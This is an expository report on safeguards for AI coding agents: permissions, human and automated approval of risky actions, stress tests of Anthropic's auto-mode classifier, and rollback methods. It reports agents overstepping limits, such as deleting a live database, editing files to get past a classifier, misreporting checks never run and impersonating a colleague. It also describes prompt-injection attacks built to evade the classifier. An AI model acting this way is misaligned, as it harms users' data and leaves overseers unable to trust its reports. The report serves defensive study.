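The guardrail recognized only 56% of the proposed actions that its own recovery driving could not save the car from, because it overestimated its ability to recover. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are harmful, and few companies have one for their databases. In addition, each guardrail learns only one definition of failure.

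Pandya and colleagues chose tasks in which stopping is impossible or harmful, whereas most office tasks can be paused. Designers can still use the main idea without training anything. Before an agent starts a task that would be dangerous to abandon, they can specify a safe stopping state and a way to reach it. For a database move, this might be a script that puts the old database back into service. The limits on the agent should always permit that script, in line with Leveson's rule that actions leading to a safe state should be easy.

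### What limits cost, and the case for trusting the model

Limits take work to set up and go out of date because each new kind of task needs new permissions. When an agent fails for lack of a permission, the quickest fix is to give it a credential that permits everything. Parallax's strict setting would block more than a third of ordinary actions if the 50 test cases were typical. Fokou expects people to switch off a safety layer that interrupts them that often, as they did with antivirus programs that interrupted them too much. The default setting is usually the better choice because it avoids this problem, although it lets a few more attacks through.

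Providers could remove much of the setup work by making the safe option the default. Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that disasters like these are failures of tools, not of agents. His company, Prisma, makes database tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the PocketOS case supports part of it. If Railway's API had delayed deletions as its website did, Crane could have cancelled this one even without knowing about the danger beforehand.

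Brooker argues for placing limits outside the agent. People use agents because they find routes to a goal that nobody planned. This flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything by shaping what the agent thinks, and any such guarantee would make the agent less useful. A limit on refunds enforced outside the agent holds for any route the agent might find, even one its designers didn't foresee. Brooker still values careful prompting because it makes agents succeed more often and at lower cost, but he does not consider it sufficient for safety.

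There is also a case for relying more on a capable model's judgement. A model that understands the task can often choose the right action when fixed rules permit two. When Fokou gave the attacks to three models in the ordinary way, without the engine's checks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused all of them. In Pandya and colleagues' shopping test, GPT-4o stayed within budget in seven of eight cases without special training, the same number as the guardrail. On this view, companies should put less effort into restrictions and more into choosing good models and telling them what matters.

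This evidence is weaker than it looks for honest mistakes, the errors that matter most here. Fokou's attacks were requests that a model could recognize as harmful, but an agent making an honest mistake doesn't see anything harmful to refuse. Eight shopping carts are also a small sample, and in the driving test GPT-4o reached the goal in only 32% of runs. PocketOS was already following the advice to use a good model. Crane stresses that he chose the most capable one on the market and gave it explicit safety rules. Newer models may make such mistakes less often, but a company can't tell from a lower average rate whether the next mistake will affect a scratch file or its only database.

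Better judgement justifies wider permissions where mistakes would do little harm. A company might extend the permissions of an agent with a good record one operation at a time, first letting it change shared documents without asking, then letting it release software to a few customers. But a long record of harmless work in a staging environment is poor evidence that an agent can safely delete live data. Agents seldom need to do that, so withholding the permission does little to limit their work, even if the model is very good.

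## Approving risky actions: people and automated checks

Withholding a permission works when the agent seldom needs it, but some dangerous actions are part of the job. An agent that tidies a team's branches must be able to delete them, and sometimes it will choose the wrong ones. The harness can hold such an action until a person or software approves it. How much this helps depends on how many dangerous actions the reviewer stops. In one large experiment, people stopped fewer than one in seven.

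### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose an action has probability p of being dangerous and would cause a loss L if it were. A reviewer would stop a dangerous action with probability c. Asking costs k, which covers the reviewer's time, the delay and any harmless actions the reviewer refuses by mistake. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the expected total is p × L × (1 − c) + k. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

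p × L × c > k.

The table applies this to three actions, each with a 1% chance of being dangerous. All the figures are invented. Asking a programmer for approval costs $2, for about a minute of their attention.

| Action | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss without review | Saved by an attentive reviewer (c = 80%) | Saved by an inattentive reviewer (c = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file with saved versions | $20 | $0.20 | $0.16 | $0.02 |
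| Deleting a shared branch | $1,000 | $10 | $8 | $1 |
| Changing a live database | $50,000 | $500 | $400 | $50 |

The harness should always ask the reviewer about the database and never about the file. It should ask about the branch only if the reviewer is attentive, because with an inattentive reviewer the prompt costs more than it saves. Without the prompt, the expected loss of $10 remains, so the designer needs a different safeguard, such as delayed deletion.

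The rule treats c as fixed, but c falls as the number of prompts rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second guard can be less safe because routine requests use up the attention needed for the dangerous one. This result comes from a model of reviewers' fatigue, not from tests on people, but an example shows how it can happen. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, and the ten that look riskiest include 80% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who sees only those ten and catches 60% of the dangerous actions among them stops 48% of all dangerous actions. A reviewer who sees all 100 but catches only 15% of the dangerous ones stops less than a third as many.

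### How habit weakens review

A programmer who approves every prompt without reading it will almost always be right, because almost every prompt is harmless. Each approval saves time and does no visible harm, so the habit grows. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) summarizes studies of older kinds of software in which people did not necessarily understand permission requests and paid less attention to warnings that kept reappearing. People also monitor automated systems less closely when they are busy with something else, and an agent's prompts often arrive in the middle of other work.

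Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Careful users could also have a high approval rate. If two prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. Users' settings are stronger evidence of carelessness. About 62% of users have switched to a mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off.

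*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the harness had approved the action automatically because of the user's settings. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, which even an attentive user could not judge from the prompt.

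Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review their agents' actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A deletion may leave no trace in the finished code, so even a thorough code review can miss it.

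Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for how much and how long they had used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, and they don't establish causation. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what has changed, were less likely to approve several types of risky action without close review, including destructive commands. This may be because a diff gives them something concrete to check.

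### An experiment with planted commands

Approval rates can't show how many dangerous actions people catch, because nobody knows how many of the approved actions were dangerous. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, a setting in which an automated check replaces most of the prompts.

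The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The rest of this table follows from Anthropic's figures for how often the testers and the check disagreed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People stopped only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so a second review by similar people, paying the same amount of attention, would have added little. They might do better if the check had already removed most of the prompts they had to review.

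The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. Habit could explain the drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the planted prompt at random. The drop may instead reflect that testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth.

The study has other limits. Anthropic sells the product it was testing and used the results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers from August 14, 2026. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people protecting their own projects may read more carefully. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager agent's real errors tend to look like sensible problem-solving,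 and both people and the automated check may do worse on those. The gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but 13.6% is an estimate only for paid testers facing one type of test.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

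This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions were flagged. For example, the two modes would be equally safe if each produced ten harmful sessions in every 10,000. But if the safety systems flagged 159 of the 10,000 manual sessions and 417 of the 10,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Nothing suggests this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

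### Reviewing plans and setting standing rules

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. A plan appears once, before the work starts, and describes the job in terms the user can compare with what they wanted. If the agent has misunderstood the request, the user can see this more easily in "Delete all remote branches older than a year" than in a long command with a search pattern.

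However, people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is unsafe, so the 39% does not measure how often they catch dangerous actions. A plan also leaves out whatever the agent has not yet discovered. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume after it encountered a credential mismatch partway through a routine job, and a plan written beforehand would probably not have included the deletion. Approving a plan protects against such departures only if the harness compares later actions with the plan and asks for approval again when they diverge.

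Letting people set rules in advance can also reduce prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who were not software professionals. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve each action, and another had an automated reviewer. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

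The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than requiring approval for every action did, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only "allow" and "never" rules settle a decision in advance, and people had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

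Yan's counts imply that the group with standing rules blocked about 40% of unrequested actions and the group asked to approve each action blocked about 60%. The latter is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The two studies differ in many ways, but Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, more than a third of them unrequested, and supervising was their whole task. They had little time to get used to approving actions and frequent reasons to block them. The contrast fits the view that people can review well when prompts are few and often matter.

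### How Anthropic's automated check works

An automated reviewer doesn't tire, and asking it costs seconds of computing instead of a person's attention. In terms of the rule, k is so small that the harness can afford to ask about many more actions. In its earlier engineering post, from March 2026, Anthropic describes how auto mode handles each tool call:

1. If the tool can't change anything, as with reading or searching files, the harness runs the call at once. It does the same for narrow actions that the user has approved in advance, such as running a code formatter. It suspends broader permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands avoid the check.
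2. If the call edits a file inside the project, the harness also runs it, on the reasoning that saved versions let people review the change afterwards.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a *classifier*, a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block". In the first stage it answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier examines it again and reasons through the case before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so this slower step is rare.
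5. If the classifier blocks the action, the harness tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

The classifier works from more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of stored data, plus exceptions and a description of which systems the user trusts. It also judges whether the user authorized the action. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting them in bulk.

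For this judgement, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. An agent might write "this branch is definitely mine", and a classifier that read this could accept it without evidence. Tool output can contain an attacker's planted instructions, so leaving it out protects the classifier from them. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

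Because of this omission, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or guessed it. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier a few facts directly. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the current state of the repository (the project's store of code and past versions).

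Because the check relies on the user's words, it also offers little protection from the user's own mistakes. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access agents' defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every tool call tested when the instruction was in the user's message. If a user wrongly states that db-2 is a test database and orders the agent to wipe it, the classifier has clear evidence of consent and no evidence of the danger. Anthropic now makes an exception for some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, which auto mode should refuse even when the user asks for them.

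### Results on ordinary work

Anthropic's March results came from two sets of real tool calls. In 10,000 calls from employees' ordinary work, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4%. In 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it missed 17%, or about nine. Because the second set is so small, a rough 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 9% to 30%.

The true miss rate could be higher than the rate measured on the 52 cases, for two reasons. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude errors that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the first stage, and a check usually performs better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones.

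What these rates mean in practice depends on how common dangerous actions are. The table assumes two in every 1,000.

| Reviewer | False blocks | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 85 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Both stages | 4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| A person who catches 13.6% | not measured | 0.3 | 1.7 |

For every 1,000 actions, the second stage removes 81 false blocks and lets through about 0.2 additional dangerous actions. About 70% of the full check's blocks are still mistaken, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. A false block usually means the agent has to make one more attempt. This error rate would be intolerable if each block stopped the work until a person responded.

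In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program). The agent attempted a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The classifier treated the user's request as permission, although it didn't mention force-pushing. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

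### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous tasks

Misjudged consent should matter most when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 such requests in April 2026. The requests involved four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing old files from cloud storage. They varied in how specific they were, how many targets they could cover and how much was at stake. A fixed list defined which targets the user had authorized, and any action on another target counted as dangerous.

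The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous ones (95% interval 74% to 87%).

| Actions | Dangerous | Missed | Harmless | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the edits that auto mode allows without a check. The simulated systems kept their lists of jobs and of stored files in ordinary project files. When the agent could not find the proper command to remove something, it edited the list instead. Ji and colleagues don't interpret this as evasion, since the agent was using the handiest tool. The storage task accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, most of them edits of this kind. Without that task, the miss rate is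 64%.

The remaining gap reflects harder cases. In one request, the user was allowed to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not its neighbour job-dev-4812-s. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know which jobs exist and who owns them, and that information is in tool output that the classifier doesn't receive. The classifier missed 94% of dangerous actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request was broadest. The mix of tasks explains part of the difference, but a command that deletes a single wrong thing also looks less suspicious than one that deletes many.

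The two figures also count different events. Anthropic's cases were serious enough for somebody to refuse or flag them, while the stress test counts every action on an unauthorized target. Ji and colleagues say that their rate is not comparable with Anthropic's and does not contradict it. They tested one model with one run per request, in artificial environments, and used another model to judge the actions. A person who rechecked 50 of the judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic has also changed the check since April.

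Auto mode's miss rate depends on the work, so neither 17% nor 81% applies everywhere. The share of actions that are dangerous, set at two in 1,000 in the base-rate table, also varies with the work. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a benchmark of vague requests to agents that run live systems, 56% to 68% of runs crossed at least one boundary. A company whose staff mostly ask for code changes can plan with figures near Anthropic's. If staff make vague requests such as "clean up the old jobs" on a shared cluster, the company should expect more dangerous actions and a less reliable check, and should test the check on its own requests before relying on it.

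### Judging a command by its effects

Auto mode shares a weakness with most human approval prompts. Both present the text of a command, which may not show what the command will do. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but a project file called a Makefile determines what it deletes, which could include the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the isolated environment, runs the command there with the network off, and records the effects. A separate model receives the user's request and a short report of those effects, such as changed files and attempts to connect to the internet. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

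They compared it with other checks on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks with varied risks. The second has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks is paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command, and blocking the harmless task is a mistake.

| Approval | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm in hidden-damage tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
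|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode (with a substitute model) | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode in this test used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its figures don't apply to the product as Anthropic sells it. The comparison between the two designs is still fair, because Caper's approver used the same model. When Wu, Chen and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper and changed nothing else, harm in the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

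A stricter approver could not have achieved this. Without the report of effects, Caper's approver allowed harm in only 17.6% of the hidden-damage tasks, but it also blocked 61.8% of their harmless twins. A harmful task and its twin look identical from the text alone, so a reviewer who sees only the text has to approve both or refuse both. In one case, the user asked the agent to run a database migration, and the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver blocked the command because of the apparent data loss, and the agent then backed up the database and ran only the harmless part.

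The method works for effects that stay inside the isolated environment. PocketOS, however, lost its database through a web request to its hosting company, and a trial run on a laptop could not have shown the result. With the network off, Caper would have reported an attempt to connect, and the approver would have had to guess what the request would do. A service can supply this information by offering a preview that lists what a request would delete, without deleting it. The list would help human approvers as much as automated ones.

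### Other developers' checks and deliberate attacks

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. According to Wu, Chen and colleagues, when Codex runs with its default restrictions, Auto-review checks only requests that reach outside the agent's workspace. An enforced limit therefore governs most actions, and a model judges the exceptions. This keeps the number of reviews low, but other safeguards must deal with damage within the workspace.

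The only direct comparison of auto mode and Auto-review tested planted instructions rather than mistakes. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference comes from the models themselves. Without any check, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On these figures, Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop.

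An attacker who studies a check can get past it more often. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened auto mode. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, auto mode now caught about half of those it had previously missed. These attacks are a better guide than the 52 overeager actions to how auto mode would handle a model working against its safeguards.

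### Dividing the work between people and software

The rule for when to ask also helps decide which actions a person should review after an automated check. In the first table, the expected loss is $10 for the shared branch and $500 for the live database. If the check misses 17% of harmful actions, the expected loss falls to $1.70 for the branch and $85 for the database. An attentive reviewer who catches 80% of what the check misses would save another $1.36 on the branch, which is less than the $2 cost of asking, and $68 on the database. Even an inattentive reviewer who catches only 10% would save $8.50 on the database. The harness should therefore rely on the check alone for the branch but still ask a person about the database.

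If the request was vague and the check misses 81%, as in the stress test, the branch's remaining expected loss is $8.10, and asking an attentive person is worthwhile again. These calculations assume that the person is no more likely to miss an action because the check missed it, which may be too optimistic. They still match Anthropic's advice, given alongside its favourable results, that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

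They also match what developers say they want. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. When a request is ambiguous, the harness should have the agent ask the user a question instead of showing a command to approve. For example, the agent could ask, "Do you mean the branches on your computer or the ones on the server?" Only the user knows the answer, and they can't give it by clicking "yes".

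Companies can measure c for their own staff by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. Every few weeks, the harness asks a person to approve a dangerous command and records the response, but does not run the command even if it is approved. If people approve most of these commands, the approval prompts provide little protection, and the company can show fewer of them or move the decision elsewhere. The tests may also keep reviewers more alert, because they will see dangerous prompts from time to time.

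## Detecting errors and undoing their effects

Some dangerous actions will get past any reviewer. The harm they do then depends on how soon somebody notices and how much of the effect anyone can undo. Researchers have made agents much better at undoing their own changes to files. Noticing that something has gone wrong is harder, and some effects cannot be undone.

### Recovery-oriented computing

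In the early 2000s, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford argued that builders of internet services focused too much on preventing failures and too little on recovering from them. In *Embracing Failure*, Brown and Patterson (2001) called the alternative *recovery-oriented computing*, which starts from the premise that hardware, software and people inevitably fail.

The usual measure is availability, the share of time for which a service works. Patterson (2002), in *An Introduction to Dependability*, calculates it as

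availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair).

Suppose a service runs for 1,000 hours on average before it fails and then takes 10 hours to repair. Its availability is 1,000/1,010, or 99.01%. Doubling the time to failure or halving the repair time would raise it to the same 99.50%, since 2,000/2,010 equals 1,000/1,005.

Fox's *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* gives practical reasons to work on repair. Engineers can measure a repair that takes hours or days, but they would need many years of operation to check a manufacturer's claim that a disk lasts 120 years. Short outages also do less damage to a company's reputation. In April 2002, most of eBay's services were down for 280 minutes. A six-minute outage every week would have given about the same availability over a year but would probably not have made the news.

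The analogy with agents is imperfect in several ways. A service that is down does no harm beyond its absence, while an agent may keep acting on its mistake until somebody stops it. A crash is also usually obvious, but a wrong deletion may go unnoticed for weeks. If nine of the ten hours in the example are spent noticing the failure, halving the one remaining hour raises availability only to 99.06%, while halving the time to notice raises it to 99.45%.

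Restarting a failed server often works because the cause of the failure was temporary. Course notes from the University of Washington, *undo & selective replay*, distinguish such failures from deterministic ones, which recur unless somebody changes the input, the code or the environment. An agent that restarts with the same misunderstanding is likely to fail again.

### Evidence that agents ignored

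*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of six systems, taken from two public collections. In each system, several agents share a task, such as answering a question or writing a program. A language model read the full record of each run and noted where the first consequential error entered, whether anything contradicted it and which controls could have caught it.

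The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the agent had the information it needed but still made a wrong decision. In 26%, it made something up, for example by reporting a check it had never performed.

In 68 runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), agents had the evidence in their input and did nothing about it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

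Agents seldom fixed a problem after it was noticed. An agent or a tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form.

The 88% probably overstates how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the sample contains only failed runs, and an agent that notices and corrects its error will often succeed. A language model made the annotations, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators on the same questions. They did compare the annotated origin of each error with an existing human label for the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of them. The two need not match exactly,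 because an early false assumption can lead to a decisive mistake much later.

### Which checks would have reached the errors

The annotating model also judged which controls could have both observed each error and reached the state it affected. It could count more than one control for the same run.

| Control | Runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 70 (74%) |
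| A task contract that fixes the goal and the permitted actions at the start | 64 (67%) |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 (43%) |
| A rule that stops a run when it makes no progress | 38 (40%) |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) |
| Human review | 31 (33%) |
| Tests | 20 (21%) |

Nobody reran the tasks with these controls in place, so the table is only a guide to where to look and can't be used to estimate how many failures each control would prevent. A judge can read the evidence and still dismiss it, as the agent checking the gyms did.

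A judge of this kind has to read tool output, which Anthropic withholds from its approval classifier to keep planted instructions out. A harness can use both the judge and the classifier if the judge can pause a run but never authorize an action. Planted text could then cause a needless pause or suppress a warning, but it could not get an action approved.

Checking the environment can be very simple. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and moved the files one at a time to a folder that didn't exist, which destroyed them. It then listed the old folder, found it empty and declared that stage complete. If the harness had looked for the first file in its new location before allowing the second move, the user would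 have lost one file at most.

The harness can hide a failure. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 runs by one of the systems and found that 26 had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of these, the harness still printed a final answer, which no agent had written. A harness should report the crash instead, or later checks will evaluate an answer that didn't come from an agent.

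Going back to an earlier state may not fix an error that has been found. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated the error.

### Four classes of action

How much anyone can repair depends on what the agent did. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes actions that have no effect from the reversible, compensable and irreversible actions described earlier.

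| Class | What anyone can do afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is nothing to undo | Reading a file; querying a database |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it; turning a setting on, then off |
| Compensable | Another action makes the result acceptable, at a cost | Sending a correction to an email; cancelling a ticket for a fee |
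| Irreversible | Nothing, or nothing at a tolerable cost | Making a payment that has settled; deleting the only copy of some data |

Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent". In most writing on software, an idempotent action has the same result whether it runs once or twice. Setting a price to $10 is idempotent in that sense, but it still changes the price.

They use the classes to decide how far back an agent should go when a user changes a request halfway through. Suppose an agent has compared venues, booked a hall and emailed the guests when the user changes the date. Booking the hall is the first action that conflicts with the new date and can't be exactly undone, so the agent should return to the point just before it. The agent cancels the hall, sends the guests a correction and keeps its research on venues. In simulated planning, travel and publishing tasks, agents that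 followed this rule did about as well as agents that started over, and wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

How reversible an action is depends on the circumstances as well as on the tool. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help. And the changed state must not have been seen or acted on by anyone outside. Deleting a file therefore becomes reversible if the harness saves a copy first.

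Real tools are harder to classify than the examples suggest. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. He was not an independent reviewer, so these figures do not measure the labels' accuracy, but they show how much a label depends on assumptions about who might see a change or reverse it. Testing the undo procedures exposed further problems. For example, the documented way to take back a commit (a saved change) in git did not restore everything when a merge was in progress. Designers should test an undo under the conditions in which the agent will need it.

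### The agent's memory and the world

Zhai and colleagues also distinguish an agent's memory from the state of the world. The harness can always restore the text in the model's input by cutting it back to an earlier point. Whether it can restore files, accounts and other people's inboxes depends on which actions the agent took.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory could have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

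Restoring only an agent's files or only its memory can cause new errors. If the harness restores only the files, the agent may rely on a file that no longer exists. If it restores only the memory, the agent may repeat something it has already done.

Notes that an agent keeps between sessions are harder to repair than the current input. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on such lasting information and found that researchers had concentrated more on storing and retrieving it than on recovering from errors in it. If an agent has already copied a false note into a summary, deleting the note doesn't remove the error from the summary. A record of where each statement came from lets the harness find the copies.

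### Checkpoints, compensation and held messages

A *checkpoint* is a saved state to which the harness can return. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system whose checkpoints combine the agent's memory with its files:

1. Each time the model is about to choose an action, the harness saves the model's input and records any changes to files in the workspace.
2. If the agent concludes that it is stuck, it asks to rewind. The harness lists the earlier checkpoints and summarizes what happened after each one.
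3. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which approach failed.
4. The harness restores the files and the model's input to that point. It takes the results of earlier commands from its log instead of running them again.
5. The harness adds the note to the restored input, and the agent continues from there.

A checkpoint covers only what the harness can save. For actions on other services, the harness can keep a log of compensating actions, a method that database researchers call a *saga*. Suppose an agent at a car-rental firm books a car, charges the customer $200 and then awards loyalty points for the payment. The log would work like this:

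1. Before each action, the harness writes down the action and how to compensate for it. If the harness crashes, the log shows what may have happened.
2. After the action, it records any details that the compensation will need, such as the payment number for a refund.
3. If a later check finds an error, the harness starts with the newest entry. It removes the points, refunds the $200 and cancels the booking.
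4. It marks each compensation as complete, so that an interruption does not lead to a second refund. If one fails, it alerts a person.

The order matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the harness cancelled the booking first, the payment system might no longer have a record to refund against.

Some effects are easier to delay than to compensate for. Zhai and colleagues suggest arranging work so that irreversible steps come late. For email, the harness can put the agent's messages in an outbox, check the finished work and send them only if it passes. If the work fails, the harness discards the messages and no customer receives the wrong information. This doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to continue, and it delays messages that may be urgent.

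Restoring an old state can also destroy good work that others have done since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later additions. Comparing the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file preserved the colleague's work when the agent and the colleague had edited separate paragraphs, but left the conflict unresolved when their edits overlapped.

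*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) addresses the same problem in an email system. Its method has three steps: rewind, repair and replay. An administrator who discovers a damaging mistake returns the system to an earlier state and corrects the mistake. The system then replays the users' logged activity from after that point, so new mail isn't lost, and compensates for any differences users might see. The prototype ran only slightly slower than an ordinary mail system and could keep days or weeks of activity on one disk.

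### How well rewinding works

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind with GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, their own set of 82 long engineering tasks, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, rollback-induced reflection, in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*. The table gives their results with DeepSeek-V3.

| Method and test | Success without rewinding | Success with it |
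|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind, MettleBench | 62.2% | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 78.7% | 83.1% |
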